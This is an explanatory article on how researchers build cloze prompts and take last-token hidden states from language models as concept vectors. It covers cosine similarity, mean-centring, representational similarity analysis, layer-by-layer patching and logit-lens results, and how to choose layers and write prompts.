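# Cloze prompts for extracting concept representations from language models

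## Fill-in-the-blank prompts, hidden states and concepts

A cloze prompt is a text with a gap that one concept fills. For example, nearly every English speaker would complete "Earth's natural satellite is the" with "moon", and so will a capable language model (a program trained to predict how a text continues). Before the model produces a word, it computes a long list of numbers that determines its prediction, so the list has to reflect, in some form, what the description picks out. Researchers who study concepts inside such models copy this list and treat it as the model's representation of the concept MOON (capitals for the concept, lower case for the word). With a few hundred such lists, they can test whether MOON lies closer to PLANET than to BREAD, whether the model arranges concepts as people do, or how the model's writing changes when they add one of the lists back in.

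### From text to vector

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The example comes to about six: "Earth", "'s", "natural", "satellite", "is" and "the". The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers that it learned in training) and sends the six vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part then works on each vector separately. Both add their output to what is already there, as the equation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) shows:

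h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(ℓ), the vector that one token has after layer ℓ, is a *hidden state*. The running sum is also called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel, in which every layer takes its input from the sum and adds its result back. They also point out that the stream at one token often has room for information about other tokens. Extraction from cloze prompts depends on this, because the last token of the example is "the", while the representation we want is of the concept.

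In GPT-type models, attention at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. The hidden state at "Earth" therefore contains no information about "satellite", and only the last token's state can draw on the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model normalises the last token's hidden state and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives a score for each possible next token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and "moon" gets one of the highest. The *last-token state* is the hidden state at the final token, at whichever layer the researcher chooses.

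Mistral-7B, the open model that Robbani examined in *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A six-token prompt produces 6 × 33 = 198 hidden states, counting the starting vectors. The researcher typically keeps one of these states, or averages the corresponding states from several prompts and subtracts a baseline. The resulting vector is the *concept vector*.

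The hidden state of a word like "the", which has little meaning of its own, can carry a lot of information from the surrounding text. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the hidden states of the same word in different sentences, in three early models (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2). The hidden states of "the", "of" and "to" varied more between sentences than those of almost any other words, though the meanings of these words hardly vary. The differences must come from the surrounding text, but the variation alone doesn't show whether that text supplies a concept or just topic and grammar.

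### The cloze test and the place of the gap

Wilson Taylor introduced the "cloze procedure" in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. As McKamey recounts in *Getting Closure on Cloze* (2006), the tester deletes words from a passage, systematically or at random, and asks people to restore them; the more words they restore, the easier the text. Taylor took the name from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the ability to complete a familiar pattern with a missing piece. One of his examples was "Chickens cackle and ___ quack". Cloze scores may not depend much on closure in this general sense. When McKamey gave a battery of tests to 48 second-language students, their grammar and reading scores predicted their cloze scores, but their scores on nonverbal closure tests did not.

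Taylor himself would probably not have called the moon prompt a cloze. Andy Matuschak's notes (2022) on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure" quote a passage in which Taylor distinguishes his method from sentence-completion tests, where the examiner picks the missing words to test particular knowledge. A researcher who starts from MOON and writes a sentence with a gap for it is writing a sentence-completion test, as is anyone who uses gaps to test which facts a model has learned. All of these are now called cloze prompts.

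In psycholinguistics, the cloze probability of a word is the share of people who offer it as their completion. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) compares such human answers with the predictions of several models. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often wrote "hive", then "swarm", then "bee", while GPT-2 put "bee" first. This sentence would make a poor extraction prompt because the hidden state at its end has to support several answers at once. Across the whole set, the models' ranking of the human answers correlated with the human ranking at less than 0.5. Those models were small and old (none in the ranking comparison had more than 2.8 billion parameters), so the figure is no guide to current ones. It is still a reason to check what a model predicts for the gap before assuming that the prediction matches the word the prompt's writer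 had in mind.

Another problem with Taylor's chicken sentence for this purpose is that its best clue, "quack", comes after the gap. A left-to-right model has to predict the missing word from "Chickens cackle and" alone, which could continue in many ways. Reordering the sentence, for instance as "The farm birds that quack are called", fixes this by putting the gap at the end, after all the clues.

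In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model of the same name by selecting 15% of the tokens in each text, replacing most of them with a special mask token, and having the model recover the originals from the words on both sides. They credit Taylor's cloze test as the inspiration. In a masked model like this, the gap can be anywhere in the prompt, not just at the end, and the vector at the mask serves the same purpose as the last token's hidden state in a GPT-type model. The large models now used for conversation and writing mostly generate text from left to right, so recent cloze prompts nearly always end at the gap.

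### Concepts, words and tokens

The same word can name different concepts, as "bat" names an animal and a piece of sports equipment, and different descriptions can pick out the same concept. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", which share almost no words but both describe MOON. If vectors are to stand for concepts, these two descriptions should lead to similar vectors, and the two senses of "bat" should lead to different ones. Xu and colleagues describe the process in two steps. The model encodes a description, given its context, into a hidden state, and then predicts a word from that state. They take the concept to be the latent representation that the model uses to generate the word. Their earlier paper,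 *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), calls the state at the last position a "summary" of the input, which is more cautious and perhaps more accurate, since a summary can include much besides the concept.

Many concepts also take several tokens to name, but the model predicts only one at a time. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "black hole". A method that translates a hidden state into single vocabulary tokens can return "black", but "black coffee" begins with the same token. Averaging the vectors of the two tokens doesn't help either, because "hole black" would have the same average. A model completing a cloze prompt can therefore be starting to name the right concept even though its next token is only a fragment of the name. Two prompts can also share a next token even though their target concepts (the concepts they are meant to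 bring out) are unrelated.

Hidden states can lie far apart even when the next token is the same. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped hidden states from the second-to-last layer by the token that actually came next in Wikipedia text. In 13 of 14 models, between 79% and 91% of the variance was within these groups. Some of this spread presumably comes from places where the model was not expecting that token, so a prompt with one obvious answer may produce less spread. But a single last-token state clearly contains much that is specific to its sentence.

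The alternative is a *naming prompt*, which contains the word for the concept, as in "Tell me about bread". *From Associations to Activations* (2026), for example, uses "What is the meaning of the word {w}?" and averages the hidden states over the word's tokens. Such prompts are easy to make because one template works for every word in a list. Their weakness is that the input contains the word, so two vectors may be similar because the words are. A word like "bat" is also ambiguous unless something else in the prompt makes its meaning clear.

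With a cloze prompt, any information about MOON in the last-token state must come from the description and from what the model learned in training. But the vector may also carry traces of "Earth" and "satellite" that don't belong to the concept, and the model may infer the wrong concept.

### Comparing the vectors

A list of 4,096 numbers means little by itself, so researchers mostly compare it with other such lists. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

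For example, suppose two hidden states have only two numbers each, (11, 10) and (9, 10). Their dot product is 99 + 100 = 199 and their lengths are √221 and √181, so their cosine is 0.995. They look almost identical mostly because they share a large part, (10, 10), which is also their mean. Subtracting the mean leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which have a cosine of −1.

Real hidden states fill a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. Ethayarajh found that two random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. More recently, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages for random pairs from 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes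 the same effect using distances. In GPT-2's last layer, the centre of the cloud of token averages lies 379 units from the origin, and a typical token's average lies only about 0.3 times that distance from the centre. MOON and PLANET could therefore have a raw cosine of 0.95 and still be less alike than two random words.

*Mean-centring* fixes this by subtracting the average vector over all the concepts, which leaves only what distinguishes them. It needs more than two concepts to be informative. Abrahao proves that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K−1), whatever the vectors represent. For K = 2 that is −1, so the opposition in the example above was bound to appear and is not evidence about the two states. With more vectors, the average is still fixed by K, but the individual cosines can vary around it.

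Suppose, again with invented numbers, that MOON is (11, 10), PLANET is (10.8, 10.6), BREAD is (9, 10) and CAKE is (9.2, 9.4). The mean is still (10, 10).

| Pair | Cosine of raw states | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| MOON–PLANET | 0.9993 | 0.8 |
| BREAD–CAKE | 0.9991 | 0.8 |
| PLANET–CAKE | 0.9998 | −1 |
| MOON–CAKE | 0.9983 | −0.8 |
| PLANET–BREAD | 0.9981 | −0.8 |
| MOON–BREAD | 0.9950 | −1 |

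Centring changes the nearest neighbour of PLANET from CAKE to MOON. By the formula, the six centred cosines must average −1/3, so the only information is in which pairs lie above that average.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also starts from a table like this. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) presents RSA as a way to test computational models against measured brain activity. The numbers in a brain scan and the numbers in a model have no common meaning, so researchers can't compare them directly. Instead, they make a table for each system of how similar its responses to different items are, then correlate the two tables. The same method works for two layers, two models of different sizes, or a model and a set of human ratings. For the four concepts, a reference table with 1 for MOON–PLANET and BREAD–CAKE and 0 for the other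 pairs has a correlation of 0.42 with the raw cosines and 0.99 with the centred ones.

Centring is less dependable in practice. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) applied it to steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the hidden states to change what the model writes. In GPT-J, centring helped at the best layer but not at every layer. Robbani took last-token states from Mistral-7B for prompts describing 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and used RSA to compare the distances between these states with the distances between the groups' real answers in Pew surveys. Centring raised the correlation over all groups from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three kinds of group that Robbani checked (one kind is age combined with party). Robbani attributes the overall gain to differences of scale between the kinds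 and does not use centring. Centring a mixed list of animals, tools and foods could likewise raise the overall correlation while lowering it within each category, which researchers can check by computing the RSA correlation inside each category as well as over the whole list.

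## What the last token's hidden state holds, layer by layer

In "Earth's natural satellite is the", attention has to carry any information about the moon to the final "the", which takes many layers. A state from layer 3 may contain little about the description, while a state from the last layer mostly serves to predict "moon". States from the layers in between contain the concept along with other information the prediction depends on, such as the language of the answer.

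### How the description reaches the last token

The attention part of a layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel. For the last token, each head computes a query vector from that token's hidden state, and a key vector and a value vector from the state of every token in the prompt. The dot product of the query with each key gives one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

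output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Suppose a head gives "satellite" a weight of 0.7, "Earth" 0.2 and the other four tokens 0.1 in total. Most of what this head adds at "the" then comes from the state at "satellite". Earlier layers also applied attention at "satellite", so that state may already include information from "Earth" and "natural", and the head can pass this partly combined description to the last token.

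Most of the evidence comes from prompts that ask for a fact, such as "The capital of France is", which has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an answer. Geva and colleagues (2023) described three steps in English models. The model adds facts about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token, copies information about the relation and the subject to the prompt's last token, and then extracts the answer there, mainly through attention. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested this account on three multilingual models by blocking attention between the last token and chosen earlier tokens, in about a fifth of the layers at a time, and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Blocking the subject lowered the probability most in later layers, while blocking the remaining tokens lowered it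 at nearly all depths. In the two GPT-type models, XGLM and EuroLLM, the feed-forward parts did much of the final extraction for most languages.

A description such as "the round, glowing object in the night sky" doesn't name a subject whose facts the model could look up, so the model has to combine several clues. These experiments don't show where it does that.

### The relation comes before the answer

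After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's state alone, and the concept MOON isn't enough to determine that token. The right continuation is "moon" after "is the", "lune" in a French prompt, perhaps "The" after a question, and "B" in a multiple-choice test where the moon is the second option. So the state also has to reflect the relation, the language, the expected kind of word and the answer format.

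In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) tested which layers of Mistral-7B-instruct hold information about the relation and which hold information about the subject. Their prompts followed a template, as in "Given banana, the color of this fruit is", and covered 3,500 subject-answer pairs across 22 relations. They added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored the original hidden states one at a time. If restoring the last token's state at some layer made the answer more likely again, that state contained information about the subject. They then repeated the test with noise on the relation. The last token's state contained information about neither at layers 0 to 3, only the relation at layers 4 to 15, and both at layers 16 to 31.

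Wang and colleagues then transplanted last-token states from one prompt into another, for example from a prompt about the capital of France into one about the currency of Japan. If the states contain only the relation, the model should answer "Tokyo", and if they also contain the subject, it should answer "Paris". They copied the states of all layers up to an end layer, moving the end layer through the model step by step. The table gives the range of results over ten relations.

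| End layer | New relation, original subject ("Tokyo") | Answer of the donor prompt ("Paris") |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 2–8% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 82–91% | 3–9% |
| 18–32 | 2–6% | 87–98% |

The noise test detected the relation at layer 4, but transplants rarely worked before layer 9. Early traces of the relation may be too weak to change an answer. Transplanting the later relation states also worked in prompts with no question, such as "Given Japan,". For most relations, the model then answered about as accurately as with the full prompt, though not for harder ones such as a company's CEO.

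Fierro and colleagues found the same sequence in their multilingual models. They put the last-token state of "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". The models often predicted "Berlin" when the state came from the middle layers and "Paris" when it came from later layers.

Mistral's layer-10 states for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" would group together because both prompts are about a country's capital, before either state contains the answer. If all prompts use the same relation, mean-centring removes most of this shared part. But if the animal prompts are about what something is called and the tool prompts are about what people use for a job, centring leaves that difference in place, and it can be mistaken for a difference between animals and tools.

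### Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is a way to inspect a hidden state without transplanting it. It applies the model's final step (normalisation, dot products with the vocabulary vectors, softmax) to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Doing this at every layer gives a probability for every possible next token at each one.

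In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied it to three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens for the model and have single-token English translations. The model had to produce each Chinese word by translating it from another language, repeating it, or inferring it from a sentence with a gap. The cloze prompt for FLOWER begins with two demonstrations (solved examples), followed by a sentence describing something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens. The gap is at the start of the sentence, but the model answers after the word "Answer" and an opening quotation mark, so the last token comes after all the clues.

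On the translation and cloze prompts, the logit lens gave neither the Chinese word nor its English translation noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end, rising steeply in the last five layers. So on a cloze prompt written entirely in Chinese, the logit lens decoded "flower" before it decoded the Chinese word.

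For the largest model, which has 80 layers, Wendler and colleagues described three phases of a translation:

- In layers 1 to 40, the uncertainty about the next token is about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a blind guess among 32,000 tokens.
- In layers 41 to 70, it falls to 1 or 2 bits, and the English word dominates.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word takes over.

They suggest that the model joins tokens into words and words into larger units in the first phase, works with concepts in the second, and turns the concept into an output token in the third. The joining of tokens is their interpretation; they did not measure it.

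They also measured how closely the states line up with the vocabulary vectors. This figure stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Much of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that have no effect on the logit lens, though later layers can still use them. If "moon" has a low probability at layer 12, the concept may be absent, or it may be present in a form that doesn't yet make any word more likely.

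More recent results weaken the idea of a general detour through English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that English competed less with the target language in Aya-23-8B than in Llama 2 7B, and less still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. On the same hidden states, English got more weight under the logit lens than under the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, or under a method that compares a state with each language's typical states. They also found that cloze prompts produced lower peaks and more competing languages than prompts that only asked the model to copy a word.

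### Changing the language and the concept separately

The logit lens can't show whether the model uses the concept independently of the language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this with *activation patching*, which replaces a hidden state in one run with a state from another run and observes how the output changes. (The transplants described above are a form of it.) They gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts, each with five demonstrations. In their example, one prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the last-token state from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, at one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs:

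- Up to layer 11, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- From then on, it answered "libro", the Italian word for "book".

So the model had determined the output language about four layers before the concept. Varying the prompt template as well showed that until about layer 11 the state held only information specific to the template. This is direct evidence that format takes up part of the state.

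After a patch at layer 5, the later layers still copy information from the lemon prompt's own words, which can override the patched information. The experiment therefore finds the layer by which the last token has received the necessary information, but the concept may have begun to arrive earlier. In a second test that supports this reading, Dumas and colleagues replaced the states at the word to be translated, from a given layer upward, without patching the last token. The model translated the new word if the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. Replacements that began later came too late, because the last token had already taken in the old word.

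They also averaged a concept's states across prompts in five input languages. If a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average keeps the concept:

average of (concept + languageᵢ) = concept + average of languageᵢ

Averaging the states over languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. If the two parts were inseparable, the model should not have been able to translate the average. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not have this effect. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and several other models also did better with the average over languages. But these states came from the token of a word in the prompt, so the result only indirectly supports averaging the states before a gap.

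### Tests on newer models

Several studies from 2026 repeat such experiments on newer models and separate more kinds of information in the state. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds word order. In one example, a French prompt breaks off where the model should write "voiture verte" (green car), and a Dutch prompt breaks off before "rode stoel" (red chair). The noun comes first in the French phrase but second in the Dutch one. Patching the Dutch prompt's last-token state into the French run of Llama 3 8B changed the next word from "voiture" to "verte" at layer 14, to "groene" (Dutch for "green") at layer 17, and to "rode" at layer 19. The state therefore determined whether a noun or an adjective came next at an earlier layer than it determined the language, and it determined the concept last. The order was the same in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, though the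 effect of word order alone was small (at most 0.10 in probability).

This matters even for prompts in English. "Earth's natural satellite is the" could continue with "only" or "familiar" before "moon", and the more likely such a continuation is, the more the hidden state at the end of the prompt reflects an upcoming adjective.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, added a control that earlier patching studies lacked. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the last-token state from the good run into the bad one. As the control, they patched in a state from a good translation of an unrelated sentence. In Gemma-3-4B, patching at layer 16 switched many outputs to English, and the unrelated state worked just as well as the matching one. The state at this layer therefore supplied a preference for English but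 no usable information about the sentence. At layer 17, the matching state worked better than the unrelated one.

Multiple-choice questions about a passage gave a clearer result. The prompt ended in "Answer:", and the model had to write a single letter. With the matching state patched in, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With an unrelated state, it levelled off at about 26%, close to chance for four options. However, the patch may have transferred only the letter, not the meaning of the option.

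Qian and Scherrer also found that the choice of a specific language other than English mostly came later, at layers 22 to 24. Patching the last token rarely switched that choice between close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian. When all the cloze prompts are in English, the language part should be much the same in every state, so mean-centring should remove most of it.

Language and meaning also come from largely different heads. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) looked for the heads in Gemma-3-12B that mattered most for writing in the right language and those that mattered most for preserving the sentence's meaning. Only 13% of the heads in the top 5% on either measure were in the top 5% on both. Adding the typical outputs of about 1% of the heads of each kind made the model translate without instructions about as well as it did with them.

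The table puts the patching and noise results side by side, with the layer at which each part began to affect the output.

| Model | Layers | Earlier parts | Concept, subject or content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 32 | relation: 4 | 16 (50% of depth) | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | language: 12 | 16 (50%) | Dumas and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | word order: 14, language: 17 | 19 (59%) | *Separating Syntax from Language* |
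| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | English: 16 | 17 (50%) | Qian and Scherrer |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | English: 18 | 19 (59%) | Qian and Scherrer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | English: 13 | 14 (44%) | Qian and Scherrer |

In all six models, item-specific information becomes usable at the last token about halfway through the layers. The exact layer depends on the experiment as well as the model. The table lists layer 19 for Llama 3 8B and layer 14 for Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models are closely related and have the same number of layers. The order in which the earlier information arrives also varies. Fierro and colleagues found that the relation arrived before the language in XGLM and EuroLLM. In mT5, whose separate encoder processes the whole prompt beforehand, both arrived at about the same time.

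### Predicting a word and representing a meaning

If the concept is usable from the middle layers onward, the choice between a middle layer and the last one depends on what researchers measure. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) used 3,085 sentences that people had completed, including the one about fearing to encounter a hive or a swarm. They applied the logit lens at each layer of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa and compared the probabilities of people's answers with how often people gave them. Agreement mostly grew from layer to layer and was highest at the last layer in all three models, with a best rank correlation of 0.45.

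In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities changed abruptly between the second-to-last layer and the last, whereas in Pythia they changed gradually. The abrupt change suggests that the last layer reshapes the hidden state to fit the vocabulary vectors, which is a reason to consider extracting from the second-to-last layer. All three models are very small by current standards, and the logit lens is biased toward the last layer because each model learned its vocabulary vectors for that layer's states.

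In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks in classifying, grouping and ranking texts, using several kinds of model, including Pythia and Llama 3. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but haven't yet specialised in the training objective, which for GPT-type models is predicting the next token.

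These results may not fully carry over to cloze prompts, because the texts in these tasks are complete and have no gap for a concept to fill. The comparison also favors intermediate layers, because a model has dozens of them but only one last layer. Even if all layers were equally good, the best intermediate layer would often score higher than the last by chance. The largest gains look too large for chance alone, but smaller ones may be partly due to it.

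Middle layers can also help with concepts whose names have several tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the tokens that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, would write later from single hidden states. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the next token is "New" and the one after it is "York". With a trained prompt, they recovered the token after next in 48% of cases, more than twice as often as by guessing from common word pairs. The middle layers worked best. The hidden state before a gap can therefore contain more of "black hole" than just the first token, and the rest may be easier to recover from a middle layer than from a late one.

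### A word's own token and the state before a gap

In a naming prompt such as "Tell me about bread", the hidden state at "bread" starts at layer 0 as the vector for that word, and later layers add context and associations. Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of 25 models to recover which word a state belonged to. The word's identity was prominent in early layers and faded with depth, while its inflection, such as singular or plural, stayed readable throughout. The model also uses the state at a word's token to predict the next token, and the exact word may matter less and less for that prediction.

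Before a gap, the order is nearly reversed. The state at "the" starts with no information about MOON, gains the concept around the middle layers, and ends close to the vector for the token "moon". An early layer that works very well for reading "bread" at its own token would therefore be useless before a gap whose answer is BREAD. The translation experiments show both cases within one prompt. In Llama 2 7B, replacing the word's own states changed the translated concept if the replacement began by layer 15, while replacing the last token's state changed it only from about layer 16 onward. So the best layer found with naming prompts can't simply be reused for cloze prompts.

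### Choosing a layer

Published layer numbers are a poor guide to a new model or a new kind of prompt, so the safest course is to test every layer. For extraction this costs little, because a single run of the model produces the states of all layers. With 300 prompts, 33 states per prompt and 4,096 numbers per state at two bytes each, the whole collection takes up about 81 megabytes. (Patching is more expensive, because each layer needs its own run. Qian and Scherrer tested all 34 layers of Gemma for one language pair and then 18 layers for the others, most of them where the effects had appeared.)

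The main danger is choosing the layer on the same concepts that the final result comes from. Suppose that 32 layers are equally good and that their measured scores differ only by independent random errors. The best of the 32 would still come out about two standard errors too high on average. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real bias is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. A sound procedure has five steps:

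1. Fix the score in advance. It could be the share of concepts for which two different descriptions lead to each other's nearest vector.
2. Divide the concepts into a selection set and a reporting set. All prompts for MOON go into the same set, since otherwise the choice of layer would already depend on a concept in the final result.
3. Compute the score for every layer on the selection set, with mean-centring done separately at each layer because the shared part changes with depth.
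4. Choose a layer inside a range of good layers, even if an isolated layer elsewhere scores slightly higher.
5. Report the score of that layer on the other concepts, along with the curve over all layers.

The curve shows whether the result depends on a lucky choice of layer. If a finding holds at layer 20 but fails at layers 19 and 21, it's probably an accident. A sharp rise from one layer to the next is normal, though, because the concept can become usable within a single layer, as the content did in Gemma between layers 16 and 17. The score should then stay high for several layers.

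Depth is easier to compare across models when given as a fraction, since layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model but only a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one. It also helps to say whether layer 0 means the starting vectors or the output of the first layer, because papers and software differ on this, and an error of one layer can be enough to miss the concept.

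## Writing a prompt whose blank is the target concept

The words just before the gap determine which token the last-token state is used to predict. After "Earth's natural satellite is", the most likely next token may well be "the". If the prompt already ends with "the", the model is about to write "moon". A cloze prompt therefore has to describe the target concept well enough that little else fits, and end exactly where the concept's name would begin.

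### Five forms of prompt

Researchers have used several forms of prompt, and the kind of token that comes next differs between them.

| Form | Example | Likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A round object that children throw and catch is called a | "ball" |
| Relation | Osaka is part of | "Japan" |
| Scene | Sharon dried the bowls with a | "towel" |
| Rating | (after a text) The amount of honesty is | "high" or "low" |
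| One-word summary | This sentence: "A jockey riding a horse." means in one word: " | "Equestrian" |

A definition prompt is like a dictionary entry with the headword moved to the end. The prompt ends in "a", so the model is about to write a singular noun that starts with a consonant sound. This type of prompt is the most direct one for any concept that a short description can identify. It works less well for concepts such as JUSTICE, because most short definitions of justice also fit FAIRNESS.

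A relation prompt names one concept and leaves a gap for another, so "Osaka is part of" is a naming prompt for OSAKA and a cloze prompt for JAPAN. The token a vector comes from determines which concept it represents. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used such prompts with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They took the state at the last token of "Osaka" to test whether the model's representation of a city contains the country it belongs to. The state at "of" is the one to use for JAPAN, but the prompt isn't ideal for this, since "the" is also a good continuation (as in "the Kansai region").

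A scene prompt describes a situation that one thing fits, without describing the thing itself. The model's state at the end of the bowl sentence has to lead it to predict "towel", but that state may also encode the kitchen and the washing-up, and it suggests a tea towel more than a beach towel. Using several different scenes for the same concept would make these details matter less.

The rating prompt comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a method for finding directions in hidden states that correspond to concepts like honesty or happiness. The prompt tells the model to consider the amount of a concept in a text, gives the text, and ends with "The amount of [concept] is". For HONESTY, this is a naming prompt whose blank calls for an amount, such as "high", so a single last-token state from it is not a vector for HONESTY.

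The method runs many texts through the same template, pairs them up, and subtracts one last-token state from the other in each pair. It scales the differences to equal length and takes their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, as the vector. The template and the word "honesty" are the same in every prompt, so subtraction removes much of what they contribute. What remains can include the difference in the amount of honesty. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

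On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 2 70B Chat chose the right answer 29.9% of the time when the researchers scored the answers by their probability, and 66% to 70% of the time when they used a truthfulness direction, depending on the texts used to find it. So the rating prompt works well for finding a scale from less to more, but it is the wrong form for a vector that should represent a concept such as BREAD or MOON.

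*Representation Engineering* also compares token positions when the prompt includes a user's random guess at the answer, such as that the happiness in a scenario is low. In Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the guess reduced accuracy on a task about the happiness of scenarios from 79.2% to 67.8% with the last-token state, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% with the state at "happiness" in the closing phrase. The larger models showed the same pattern on this task. A likely reason is that the last-token state prepares the answer, so anything that influences the answer also changes that state.

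Jiang, Huang and colleagues introduced the one-word summary prompt, called PromptEOL, in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023) to get a single vector for a whole sentence. They found that ending the prompt with "means" alone worked poorly because the model then tends to start a long explanation. For the jockey sentence, the last-token state was closest to the vocabulary vector for "The" with that ending, and closest to the one for "Equestrian" once "in one word" was added. *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (2024) puts "After thinking step by step" in front of the same template and reports steady gains, even though the model never writes out any steps.

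PromptEOL does not specify which concept should fill the blank. For the jockey sentence, the model could also produce "racing" or "horsemanship", and neither would be wrong. Replacing the sentence with a description of one particular thing turns the summary prompt into a definition prompt with a fixed ending, which is useful when a few hundred concepts all need the same last token.

### How strongly the text constrains the answer

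A text strongly constrains its gap if most people fill it with the same word. The bowl sentence is one of 282 sentences that psycholinguists had sorted by constraint. In the strongly constraining sentences, more than 67% of people had given the same word, and in the weakly constraining ones, fewer than 42% had. One weak sentence is "He always seemed to be interested in looking at the", which was meant to end in "sky". For *Masked language models directly encode linguistic uncertainty* (2022), Jacobs, Hubbard and Federmeier had 158 people complete the sentences again. The intended word had an average cloze probability of 0.71 in the strong sentences and 0.21 in the weak ones.

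In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) deliberately used even weaker sentences. The target for "Greg looked down and realized he was missing his" is "ring", which has a cloze probability of 0.15, but "wallet", "keys" and "phone" fit just as well.

The state at the end of this sentence can't stand for RING. After the last layer, the ratio of two candidates' probabilities depends only on the normalised state h and the two words' vocabulary vectors u:

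log (p(wallet) / p(keys)) = h · (u_wallet − u_keys)

If the two words are equally likely, the right-hand side is zero. Suppose that u_wallet is (1, 0) and u_keys is (0, 1). A state of (5, 0) gives "wallet" a probability of 99%. A state of (3.5, 3.5) gives each word 50%, and its cosine with the first state is only 0.71. This second state lies halfway between the directions for the two words, so it isn't a good vector for either.

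This calculation applies only to the last layer, but using a middle layer instead doesn't help. Nothing in the text about Greg favours a ring over a wallet, so no layer can recover which object is meant. At best, the state represents something like THINGS A PERSON CARRIES, which may be useful as a vector for that category but not for RING.

Jacobs, Hubbard and Federmeier tested whether hidden states show how strongly a sentence constrains its final word. They ran the 282 sentences through RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, with the final word masked, and averaged the hidden states of all tokens except the mask. They trained a simple classifier on 281 sentences to tell strongly constraining sentences from weakly constraining ones, applied it to the remaining sentence, and repeated this for every sentence. The classifier's confidence that a sentence was strongly constraining had a correlation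 of 0.43 with the cloze probability of the final word and −0.32 with the entropy of people's answers, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

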